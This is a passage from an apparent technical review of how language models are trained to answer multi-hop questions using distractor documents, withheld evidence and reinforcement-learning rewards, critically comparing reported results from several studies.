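Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning gave Llama practice with both the templates and distractors, and either could have produced the improvement. They don't report fine-tuning a second copy on the same chains without distractors and then testing both copies with distractors, which would be needed to find out whether distractors taught Llama to compose. Llama may already have been able to compose these facts and only needed practice with the task.

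They don't report this comparison for the small network either, though the outcome there is easier to predict. If each prompt contained a single chain, the answer would always be the fourth symbol. The network could reach 100% accuracy by copying that symbol, so training would not require it to find the bridge. Llama starts with what it learned in pretraining, so we can't use the same argument to predict how it would behave.

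Jiang and Bansal made this kind of comparison in 2019, using networks that predate today's language models. To create a distractor, they copied the gold document that contained the answer, then replaced the answer with a similar word and replaced the title, which usually named the bridge entity. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. The gold document says that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai. In the altered copy, a company called "Valencia Street Circuit" has its headquarters in Delhi, so a model that only looks for a headquarters finds two possible answers.

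They trained each network with and without such distractors, then tested it with and without them. One design processes the question in a single step, while the other takes two steps and can focus on a different part of the question at each. Some versions also learned to mark the sentences that state the needed facts. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Network | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, distractor test | Distractor training, ordinary test | Distractor training, distractor test |
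|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| One-step, marks evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, marks evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

Training with distractors raised every network's score on the distractor test by 6 to 15 points and changed its score on the ordinary test by at most 2 points. Training on HotpotQA questions can't explain the gain, because the networks with ordinary training were also trained on them.

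The networks may still have learned to recognise the altered documents. One possible cue was that a randomly chosen title would appear nowhere else in the prompt, so for each altered document Jiang and Bansal added a genuine one containing the same title. Networks trained without these added documents did equally well on a test that included them, so they hadn't been relying on the title. Other cues remained, such as a technology company with the name of a racing circuit, or "Delhi, Maharashtra", which puts the city in the wrong state. The test distractors came from the same procedure as the training ones, so a network could use these cues in both.

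Marking evidence made a large difference. Among networks trained with distractors, those that also marked evidence did almost as well on the distractor test as on the ordinary one. A network that looks up the headquarters doesn't need the document about Warrier to answer, but it has to find that document to mark the evidence correctly. Distractors penalise the shortcut, and training to mark evidence shows the network which facts it should have used instead.

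### Fewer distractors can work better

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, varied how many distractors a model saw in training. They trained their model, RAG-RL, from Qwen2.5 7B using reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer earned 5 points if it was correct and up to 5 for citing the gold documents, and lost 2 for each wrong citation. Answers had to follow a set format to earn any points.

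They trained separate versions on about 5,000 questions from each of three datasets. Every training prompt contained all the gold documents, but the number of distractors followed one of three plans. The table gives answer F1 on MuSiQue.

| Distractors in training | Test with distractors | Test with gold documents only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.9 | 41.2 |
| All of them in every prompt | 40.9 | 54.6 |
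| Gradually increasing from few to all | 44.7 | 61.1 |
| At most one in half the prompts, all in the rest | 47.2 | 65.1 |

The half-and-half plan did best, even on the test with distractors, though the all-distractor plan's training prompts looked more like that test. It also beat the all-distractor plan on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, by about 3 points on each when the test included distractors. With four times as many MuSiQue training questions, its lead on that dataset grew from 6 points to 9.

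The experiment shows that a model learns more from a mixture of prompts than from the hardest prompts alone. It did not test how a model would do with no hard prompts, because no version trained only on prompts with few distractors. Even under the best plan, half the prompts contained all the distractors, so the results don't rule out the idea that distractors drive learning.

Huang, Madala and colleagues think that prompts with few distractors help because the model can learn to cite documents without also having to search for them. The order of the prompts made no clear difference. Shuffling the gradually increasing plan changed the F1 score from 44.7 to 44.3. Order mattered far more for Yao's small networks, which had to learn from scratch to take more hops. Qwen could already answer some of these questions before training. The untrained model scored 43.4 on MuSiQue when the researchers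 counted the best of 32 answers to each question, which is higher than the all-distractor version's score after training.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with composition or filtering. They repeated the training but rewarded the model only for format, not for correct answers or citations. Its score on the test with distractors still rose from 25.9 to 38.0 with the all-distractor plan and to 41.3 with the half-and-half plan. So about 70% of the half-and-half plan's total gain, and about half of its lead over the all-distractor plan, didn't require any feedback on whether the model was right.

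The scores on longer questions are more suggestive. In the runs with more training data, the half-and-half plan led the all-distractor plan by 8 points on two-hop questions, 9 on three-hop questions and 12 on four-hop questions. We would expect the lead to grow with the number of hops if the half-and-half plan had made the model better at composing. But the plan's F1 score for citations on four-hop questions was only about 3 points higher (50.9 against 48.2). If the 12-point gain came from following the whole chain, we would expect the model to cite more of the documents in that chain.

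The half-and-half version also did 10 points better than the all-distractor version when the test contained only gold documents. That test had no distractors to filter out, so better filtering can't be the whole benefit. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity, because half of the half-and-half version's training prompts looked almost exactly like the test.

The advantage didn't hold for every way of training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the half-and-half plan beat the all-distractor plan by 3 points, but the gradual plan did worse than both. Under supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, the half-and-half plan scored 26.4, compared with 42.8 for the all-distractor plan. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of good example answers for the hardest prompts. A 2024 method called RAFT had already used supervised training with distractors. None of these runs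 included a test of how the model reached its answers, such as editing the bridge entity.

### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for correct answers earns the same reward whether it used the prompt or recalled the answer, and can earn it without rejecting the distractors. They therefore added a second reward, called RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward). During its reasoning, the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information from the prompt into a marked section. Another language model compares this section with the correct reference, and the first model earns the extra reward if they match.

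Their training data combined questions with a helpful hint, a distractor, both or neither. They compared supervised training on this data with reinforcement learning, which used either the reward for correct answers alone or both rewards. The table shows the scores on MuSiQue.

| Model | Distractors in the test | No training | Supervised | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
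| Qwen3 4B | Random documents | 60.4 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Hard negatives | 17.5 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Random documents | 45.0 | 45.0 | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Hard negatives | 8.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | Random documents | 57.8 | 36.7 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Hard negatives | 46.5 | 22.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

Supervised training never helped on this dataset and often did serious harm. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had. The experiments with Llama 2 and RAG-RL show that supervised training isn't always harmful, but there the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kind of question, whereas Lee and colleagues drew their training data from a general collection of tasks.

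Rewarding correct answers worked better. With hard negatives, it raised the Llama-based model's score from 8.1 to 34.3, reversing about half of the drop that the distractors had caused. Adding RARE helped all three models with random documents but lowered the scores of two of them with hard negatives. The differences between the two rewards are mostly small, and the table doesn't show how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

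RARE looks stronger across all eleven benchmarks, with the best average score for every model and every kind of distractor, but the largest reported gain is too large. The paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3 4B with random documents, up from 35.7 before training. Its stated method is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in its table is about 44.7. That is still above the 38.1 the model reached when trained with a reward for answers alone.

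RARE's most direct effect seems to be better filtering. During training, fewer of the models' chains of thought followed a distractor. But a model can earn the extra reward by finding one helpful hint, without using it to find anything else. This may be why RARE helped so little on MuSiQue with hard negatives. In a multi-hop question, a model often can't tell which passage is useful until it has found the bridge, and RARE doesn't reward it for that step.

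The comparison also lacks a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without distractors, so some of the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Rewarding passages that help only together

*MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) rewards a model for collecting several pieces of evidence. The model keeps a list of passages from a long prompt. It can add a passage, drop one, link two by explaining how they together support the answer, or give its final answer.

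To score these actions, a second model, whose weights stay fixed, reads only the question and the passages on the list. The researchers measure how improbable it finds the correct answer, using the average negative log probability per token, *ℓ*. The value of a list *E* is

*V*(*E*) = (*ℓ*(∅) − *ℓ*(*E*)) / (*ℓ*(∅) + *ε*),

where ∅ is the empty list and *ε* is a small constant. A value of 0 means that the passages don't help, and a value near 1 means that they make the answer almost certain.

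The "Glass Harbour" question shows how the rewards work. Passage 1 names the singer, Ines Corvall, passage 2 names her spouse, Tomas Reyle, and passage 4 describes another singer's marriage. Suppose the value is 0.1 with passage 1 alone, 0.5 with passage 2 alone and 0.8 with both.

- **Adding.** If the model adds passage 1 first, the value rises by only 0.1. The model also gets credit at the end for the amount the value would fall without that passage, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The immediate gain counts for 60% and the later credit for 40%, so the reward is 0.18. Without the later credit, the model would earn little for finding the first hop.
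- **Linking.** The reward for linking the two passages is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, the extra value they have together. Two passages that repeat the same information would earn nothing.
- **Dropping.** If the model had also added passage 4 and this had lowered the value to 0.6, dropping it would earn 0.2. Dropping a useful passage would cost the model points.

The second model isn't given the rest of the prompt. If the list contains only Reyle's marriage, no rival spouse makes the answer less probable, so passage 2 alone could have nearly all the value. Gao and Marttinen therefore removed questions for which a single gold passage had more than 80% of the value of all the gold passages together. In the example, passage 2 has 62.5%, so the question would stay. The filter removes the clearest shortcuts but still allows questions in which one passage has most of the value.

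The training set had 9,000 questions, 6,000 of them from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. These 6,000 had long prompts that included random documents and distractors written by a language model. Some of these distractors were partial chains, which share entities, relations or answer types with the chain needed to answer the question but lead to a wrong conclusion.

The researchers also trained versions on the same data with simpler rewards. The table gives the scores on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long texts.

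| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.9 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| Correct answers | 32.0 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Correct answers and final choice of evidence | 33.0 | 40.1 | 44.6 |
| MAVEN | 36.6 | 43.5 | 48.8 |

Training on distractors that resemble the needed chain changed scores by at most about 2 points when only correct answers earned a reward. Such distractors are therefore not enough to improve scores much on this test. Rewarding the final choice of evidence added about 1 point, and MAVEN's rewards for each action added another 3 to 4.

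The researchers also examined 150 multi-hop questions with labelled evidence, because LongBench v2 doesn't specifically test composition. After MAVEN training, Qwen2.5 14B kept over 85% of the gold passages on its list, and fewer of the passages it kept were distractors. It kept the most distractors when trained without the reward for dropping passages, and fewer of the gold passages when trained without the reward for linking.

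MAVEN clearly improved filtering. The model also kept more of the gold passages, which suggests that it was gathering evidence for each hop, because looking up a marriage alone doesn't require the passage about the recording. But the reward for linking depends only on which two passages the model names. The model would earn the same reward if its explanation of the link were wrong or didn't mention Corvall.

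The distractors in the 150 questions came from the same procedure as those in training, so the model may partly have learned to recognise them. Recognising them can't explain the gains on LongBench v2, whose texts Gao and Marttinen didn't write. They also didn't train a version with only random distractors, so it's unclear whether the partial chains helped.

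## What does a model learn from training examples that lack the needed evidence?

Researchers can remove a gold document from a training example, rather than add distractors, and still require a particular answer. If the hypothesis holds for training, such examples should teach a model to combine the remaining facts with facts it remembers. But they could also teach it to answer from memory alone, or to abstain. What the model learns depends largely on the target answer, the text that training makes more likely.

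Suppose a training prompt asks for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. It includes Lennon's biography, which names Yoko Ono, and Paul Simon's, which names Edie Brickell, but nothing about who performed the song. A researcher could give this prompt any of three targets:

| Target answer | What the model must do to produce it |
|---|---|
| "Yoko Ono" | Reach the name by any route |
| "The documents don't say who performed Imagine" | Detect the missing fact and abstain |
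| "John Lennon performed Imagine, and his biography says he married Yoko Ono" | Recall one fact and join it to one in the prompt |

With the first target, the model could recall the whole answer, guess between the two marriages, or recall Lennon and then read his biography. Training probably strengthens whichever method already works best, which for a famous couple may well be direct recall. The third target makes the model practise composition by requiring it to write the missing step.

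What the model learns also depends on which facts it can already recall. If the song is invented, the model can't recall who performed it, so training on the short target teaches it to guess or, after enough repetition, to memorise the answer.

### Training to abstain

Trivedi and colleagues proposed training models on several versions of each question's context, some with enough evidence to answer it and some without. They expected this to discourage disconnected reasoning. But as in their paired test, a model could notice that a fact is missing without connecting the others. In the example above, it could abstain just because no passage mentions the song.

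*Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) penalises a model in training for answering from a single supporting fact. After this training, models scored lower on prompts with only one such fact but still did well on the original questions. The paper treats the difference between the two scores as a measure of real multi-hop reasoning. But lowering the score on incomplete prompts increases this difference even if the model still uses a shortcut when the prompt is complete. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn not to answer from one fact alone than that it has learned to combine facts.

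Training to abstain can also discourage composition. A model that remembers Lennon and finds Ono in his biography has composed the answer, but this is a mistake under the second target in the table. Such training could produce the behaviour Cheng and colleagues observed, in which models given one fact answered "unknown" even though they remembered the other.

### RAFT

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, removed gold documents from a share of their training examples. They wanted to prepare a model for questions about a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's files, and compared this to studying for an open-book exam. Their training data has two parts:

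- *P*% of the examples: *Q* + *D*\* + *D*₁ + … + *D*ₖ → *A*\*
- (100 − *P*)% of the examples: *Q* + *D*₁ + … + *D*ₖ → *A*\*

Here *Q* is the question, *D*\* is the gold document or documents, *D*₁ to *D*ₖ are the distractors, and *A*\* is the target answer. If *P* is 80 and *k* is 4, 800 of every 1,000 examples contain the gold documents and four distractors, and the other 200 contain only distractors.

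The training target is a chain of thought that quotes the gold documents and then gives the answer, even when the prompt lacks those documents. One HotpotQA question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The target quotes a passage that links the family to the Oberoi Group and another that puts the group's head office in Delhi. Without those passages, the prompt might contain only distractors, such as one about a hotel in Jakarta. The target still quotes the missing passages, so the model has to produce them from memory. Zhang, Patil and colleagues say they remove the gold documents to make the model memorise answers.

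RAFT also removes the evidence for both hops at once, so the model cannot combine a needed fact from the prompt with one it recalls.

The researchers varied *P*, the share of training examples that keep the gold document, on HotpotQA and two sets of mostly single-hop questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The best value was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, though the paper also cites 80% as beneficial. Removing gold documents therefore helped on some datasets but not all. Where it helped, the test prompts always contained the gold document, so the benefit didn't come from learning to cope with its absence.

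In a separate experiment, they varied the number of distractors in training and tested each model with the top three documents from a search. Training on gold documents alone often gave worse results than training with distractors. Three distractors worked best for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset. The HotpotQA result fits the finding by Huang, Madala and colleagues that training with more distractors isn't always better.

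### Memorised facts or better reasoning?

*An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the RAFT experiment but kept the gold documents in every training example. Both studies fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA when the test prompts contained documents, some of them distractors.

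| Training | Zhang, Patil and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| Questions and answers, no documents | 4.4 | 27.4 |
| Documents, short target answers | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Documents, chain-of-thought targets | 35.3 | 39.5 |

RAFT's full method (last row) beat training without documents by 31 points in the original study but by only 12 in the repeat. The original study probably exaggerates the gain, because its comparison models did so badly. Zhang, Patil and colleagues attribute part of the untrained model's poor score to the style of its answers.

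Zhao and colleagues got their 12-point gain without removing any gold documents, and nearly 11 of those points came from the chain-of-thought targets. When their test prompts contained only gold documents, the same targets added less than 2 points. Written reasoning therefore seems to have mainly helped the model find the right passages among distractors. The model still scored lower on questions with a bridge entity (36.3%) than on questions that compare two things (50.7%), which are often easier to guess.

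Memorised answers can't explain most of the accuracy in the last row. A model trained on questions and answers alone, and tested without documents, scored 6.4% in the original study and 20.0% in the repeat. But RAFT's test questions concern the same collection of documents as its training questions, so familiarity with that collection may still have helped. To find out whether it did, researchers could test a RAFT model on an unfamiliar collection and see whether removing gold documents in training still helps.

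Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, trained models on multi-hop questions without documents. The questions had four answer options and were about events in 2024, after the models' pretraining data ended. Before training, Mistral 7B scored 27.6% without documents, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 65.4% with documents found by search. After training on questions and answers, it scored 81.3% without documents.

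This result may overstate how well the model composes facts from memory, because the training and test questions drew on the same event descriptions and the model could have learned many of the answers in training. It could also have learned to recognise wrong options, which language models had written. Training on the text of the events, without questions, raised the score only to 32.0%, so the text alone was not enough to produce the higher score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training on questions mixes learning facts with learning formats and shortcuts. They also gave the model trained on questions a separate output layer for choosing an option, which the other versions lacked.

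### When the model already knows the answer

A training example can contain all the needed evidence and still reward the model for answering from memory. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal, Baek and colleagues found this in instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on requests and good responses. They tuned three models of about 7 billion weights on three common datasets. At intervals during tuning, they gave the models prompts that contradicted well-known facts or described invented events, and measured how often the answer followed the prompt.

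Reliance on the prompt rose and then fell during training. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving. On questions about invented world events, its accuracy rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak often came well before the model had gone through the data once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by filtering one of the datasets, Alpaca:

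- **Memorised test facts.** They removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals, then tested the model on capitals. Reliance still fell.
- **Too few examples with context.** They kept only the examples that came with a context, about 30% of the data. Reliance still fell.
- **Contexts the model doesn't need.** They removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model found easiest to predict without the context. Reliance then barely fell.

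The last result points to examples that the model can answer from either the prompt or memory, such as a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for, accompanied by an overview of his career. In contrast, if the question is which instrument someone called Emmy played, the model can find the answer only in the prompt, which says that she loved playing the violin.

The researchers explain the rise and fall using a one-layer network with one attention head. Each input consists of a context word, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". At first, the examples that need the context cause most of the error, so training increases attention to the context. Once the network gets those examples right, most of the remaining error comes from examples with familiar answers, and the network can reduce that error by attending to the subject instead.

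To measure the effect, let *p*(*c*) be the probability of the answer in the context and *p*(*a*) that of a conflicting answer in memory. The context's share is

*M* = *p*(*c*) / (*p*(*c*) + *p*(*a*)).

Goyal and colleagues prove that, at some learning rate, *M* rises in the first training step and falls in the second. The proof assumes that at least half the examples need the context and that only the attention weights change. It shows how the reversal can happen, but real networks have many layers and train for many more steps.

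They also prove that adding known facts without context pushes attention further towards the subject. This suggests that removing the gold document from an example with a familiar answer would mainly train the model to recall the answer.

The fixes Goyal and colleagues tried had limited success. They added training examples whose contexts contradicted what the model had memorized, equal to 10% of the Alpaca data. The model then followed false biographies more often, but did no better when told to change the ending of a famous quotation. Its accuracy on SQuAD, whose contexts are true, fell from 76% to 62%.

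Later evidence is mixed. Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect of training after pretraining. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families and found that the tuned ones followed short false statements less often. But both kinds followed a coherent false passage at least 88% of the time. Part of the difference on short statements came from abstention, since the tuned Gemma model gave neither the true nor the false answer on 48 prompts, while the base model always gave one of them.

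None of this directly concerns multi-hop questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the same shift could make models worse at them, but did not test this.

### When the context makes memory unnecessary

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, studied whether useful context in training reduces what a model stores in its weights. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on difficult multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents. Depending on the version of the training data, zero, four or all eight were from the right subject. The version with zero resembles training on distractors alone.

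Models trained with more documents from the right subject did better when the test prompt contained documents that supported the right answer, but worse when it contained no documents or misleading ones. They still did worse without documents when the researchers matched the test format to the version trained on unrelated documents, so an unfamiliar format doesn't explain that result.

Researchers pretrained models with up to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of books, varying how much text a model could see at once from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on questions without supporting documents peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Longer passages contain more clues to the next word, so a model trained on them may store fewer facts in its weights. These models are small, and the best length could differ for larger ones.

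The researchers also give a theoretical argument. Let *I*ₖ(*ρ*) be the least information about a task that a model's weights must contain for its average error to be at most *ρ* when it sees *k* tokens. For any longer context *m*,

*I*ₘ(*ρ*) ≤ *I*ₖ(*ρ*),

because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and do whatever the other model does. The inequality shows that longer contexts can allow a model to store less, but not that training will lead it to do so.

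In experiments with small networks and artificial tasks, putting more examples of a rule in each prompt made the networks rely more on those examples when the rule applied to strings or binary digits. It made no difference when the task was arithmetic modulo 10. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a network relies on the context when learning to do so is easier than storing the rule.

Another experiment fine-tuned only part of the network. Training only the feed-forward layers gave better results without documents, while training only the attention layers gave better results with supporting documents but left models more easily misled. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) likewise found that models trained with context stored and used less knowledge of their own.

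In both this study and that of Goyal and colleagues, a model learned to use the context when it needed it to get the answer right. Goyal and colleagues found that reliance on the prompt fell during training even when every example had a context, but they traced the fall to questions whose answers the model already knew. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared finished models that had seen more or less relevant documents, on questions difficult enough that the models probably often needed the documents.

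Withholding evidence may therefore make a model store more facts, but storing a fact doesn't ensure that the model can combine it with others. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) taught models changed facts through fine-tuning and then asked two-hop questions. After plain fine-tuning, the models answered correctly 81–89% of the time when the changed fact was the last hop, but only about 30% of the time when another hop followed. A model that learned who performed *Imagine* from an incomplete example might therefore name Lennon but still fail a question that requires going from Lennon to Ono. Balesni and colleagues found that models had similar difficulty when a new fact came before an old one in the reasoning.

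### Rewarding memory when documents mislead

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for using memory when the documents are wrong or irrelevant. The model answers each training question several times with documents and several times without. The method then scores the answers from memory as if the model had given them with the documents in the prompt. If those answers do better, training makes them more likely even when documents are present.

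The comparison uses each answer's advantage,

*A* = (*R* − mean) / (standard deviation + *ε*),

where *R* is the answer's reward, *ε* is a small constant, and the mean and standard deviation cover both groups of answers. Suppose one of four answers with documents is right and three of four from memory are. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer from memory has an advantage of about 1 and each wrong one about −1. The method multiplies negative advantages for memory answers by a number *β*, between 0.01 and 1. On one dataset, *β* fell to 0.01 within eight training steps. Training then rewarded successful recall while barely penalising failed recall.

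The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared them with versions trained only with documents. Each cell in the table gives the documents-only version's accuracy, then Knowledgeable-R1's. A question counts as known if the model, before this training, answered the whole question correctly without documents. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

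| Model and test | All questions | Known questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 27.9% → 31.5% | 66.5% → 78.5% | 17.7% → 19.0% |
| Qwen, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.0% → 37.5% | 55.4% → 66.7% | 26.6% → 27.5% |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | 11.8% → 12.0% | 45.3% → 67.0% | 10.3% → 9.5% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 34.8% → 37.1% | 73.2% → 83.6% | 24.8% → 24.9% |
| Llama, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.2% → 45.4% | 68.9% → 81.7% | 33.8% → 35.7% |
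| Llama, MuSiQue | 16.6% → 14.7% | 61.7% → 71.1% | 13.6% → 11.0% |

Knowledgeable-R1 did 9 to 22 points better on questions that the model could already answer without documents. On the others, the difference ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. The model may have composed some of its answers to the first group from memory, but it had little success combining remembered facts with the documents to answer the second.

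The low scores on MuSiQue may partly reflect missing evidence. The researchers kept only five of the 20 paragraphs for each question. If those five were effectively chosen at random, a prompt for a two-hop question would contain both gold documents only about 5% of the time. A model would then have many chances to supply a missing hop from memory, yet Knowledgeable-R1 helped least overall on MuSiQue.

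Results are more encouraging on multi-hop questions with false documents, where Qwen scored 43.9% after Knowledgeable-R1 training and 26.9% after documents-only training. On the questions it couldn't answer from memory before training, its scores were about 28% and 16%, calculated from the paper's figures. The extra correct answers there can't be ones Qwen could already recall, so it may have joined a remembered fact to a true statement in the documents. But Knowledgeable-R1 training also included practice at answering without documents, on questions from the same dataset as the test, and Qwen could have learned some of the answers that way.

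### One hop in the prompt, the other in memory

The most direct test of the hypothesis would withhold the document for one hop during training, then test the model on chains of facts it had never seen combined. It would compare this model with a second one trained on the same questions with every document present. No published experiment seems to do exactly this, although one could easily have been missed. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* masks evidence in training, but its chains consist of arithmetic operations.

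Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, come closest to studying this question. Their prompts state one of the two facts needed for the answer, often a false one, and the model has to recall the other. For example, one question asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to recall that the tower is in Paris and then take Italy from the prompt.

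They first trained small networks on an artificial set of facts until the networks could put stored facts together in new combinations. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions with a changed fact in the prompt, using only a fifth of the entities as starting points. The examples came in three equal groups. In one, the prompt changed the first hop, so the network had to recall the second. In another, the prompt changed the second hop, as in the Eiffel Tower question. In the last, the changed fact was irrelevant, so the network had to recall both hops.

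The networks quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the changed fact. This gives the right answer whenever the prompt changes the second hop, so they scored well on those prompts without needing the first hop. They never did well when the changed fact was irrelevant, although this was the case in a third of the training examples. Networks that learned to write out the two stored hops reached 100% accuracy on new questions, so fine-tuning didn't damage composition in general.

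When Yamin and colleagues instead mixed the same kind of example into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest group. A special marker on these examples made the networks learn faster. The networks had therefore learned to combine a fact in the prompt with one in memory, and to ignore the prompt when it didn't apply. Repeating the entity in the prompt can't explain their accuracy, because that strategy fails on two of the three groups.

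Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning. The questions asked whether one event causes another. In one, the prompt says that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, and the model has to use what it knows about vegetables to decide whether rain improves his health. On questions that added a new fact like this, the models without fine-tuning scored 60–75%, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o scored about 90%. When the prompt contradicted what the models knew, scores stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning helped only slightly.

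The gain on questions with a new fact is consistent with the idea that incomplete examples can teach a model to combine facts in the prompt with facts it remembers. But the answers were only yes or no, so GPT-4o may have learned which answer usually went with this kind of prompt. Neither experiment included a model trained with both hops in the prompt, so we can't tell whether leaving one out caused the results.
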